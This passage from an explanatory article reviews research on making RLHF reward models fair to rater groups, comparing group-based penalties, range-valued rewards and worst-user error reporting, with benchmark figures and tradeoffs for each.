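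Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups the reward model had matched poorly and could fall slightly for well-matched groups, which were often the majority. They also note that a model giving every answer the same reward would fully satisfy the fairness part of the objective. Equal rewards for a religious and a secular answer, for example, wouldn't ensure that religious or secular users get the answer they prefer. Li and colleagues did not train a language model on the repaired rewards.

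*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) instead makes fairness a condition of training the reward model. Its method, Faro, adds a penalty whenever a chosen measure differs too much between groups, and raises the penalty for as long as the difference persists. One such measure is the average probability the reward model gives to the answer each rater chose.

They trained on PRISM and tested on BBQ, a set of questions designed to expose stereotypes. With a small Gemma model, this version of Faro cut the bias score on ambiguous questions from 14.7 to 6.8. Accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2% on those questions and rose from 83.2% to 83.9% on questions with clear answers. Bias fell less in two other models. But BBQ measures stereotypes about the people described in a question, and a model can avoid those while still giving some groups of users answers they don't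 want.

Requiring a reward model to give chosen answers the same average probability in every group can also conflict with calibration. For a group that splits 90/10 between two answers, a perfectly calibrated model gives the chosen answer an average probability of 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²). For a group that splits 60/40, the average is 0.52. To equalise these averages, the model has to understate the first group's agreement or overstate the second's.

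Choi and colleagues prove that a language model trained on Faro's rewards should be at least as fair, by the chosen measure, as one trained on ordinary rewards, within a small margin. Their guarantee for the reward model weakens as the smallest group shrinks. In the BBQ and toxicity tests, they used the rewards only to choose among existing answers, so these tests don't show how a language model trained on the rewards would behave.

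### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that needs no information about raters. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single number, and a wide range suggests that people disagree. They tested it on the Helpful and Harmless data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but did not tell the model which criterion each rater had used. The text could explain 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the two combined, which suggests that something hidden from the model had affected the ratings.

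They then scored each answer by the low end of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for this cautious version. The cautious version was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66.2%, compared with 68.2%).

Scoring answers by the low end of their range protects people who object to an answer, but not people who need it. Information about Pell Grants would also have a wide range, since it is worth a lot to some students and is a nuisance to the rest. Scoring it this way would make the chatbot even more likely to leave it out.

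A separate reward for each person would avoid that problem without harming the majority, but the developer would need many choices from each person and would have to know who was asking. Gowaikar and colleagues recommend reporting the error for the worst-served user alongside the average, which requires only an anonymous identifier for each rater. If a reward model is wrong about 99 users 10% of the time and about one user 60% of the time, the average error is 10.5%, so readers need the 60% figure to see how badly the model serves that one user.
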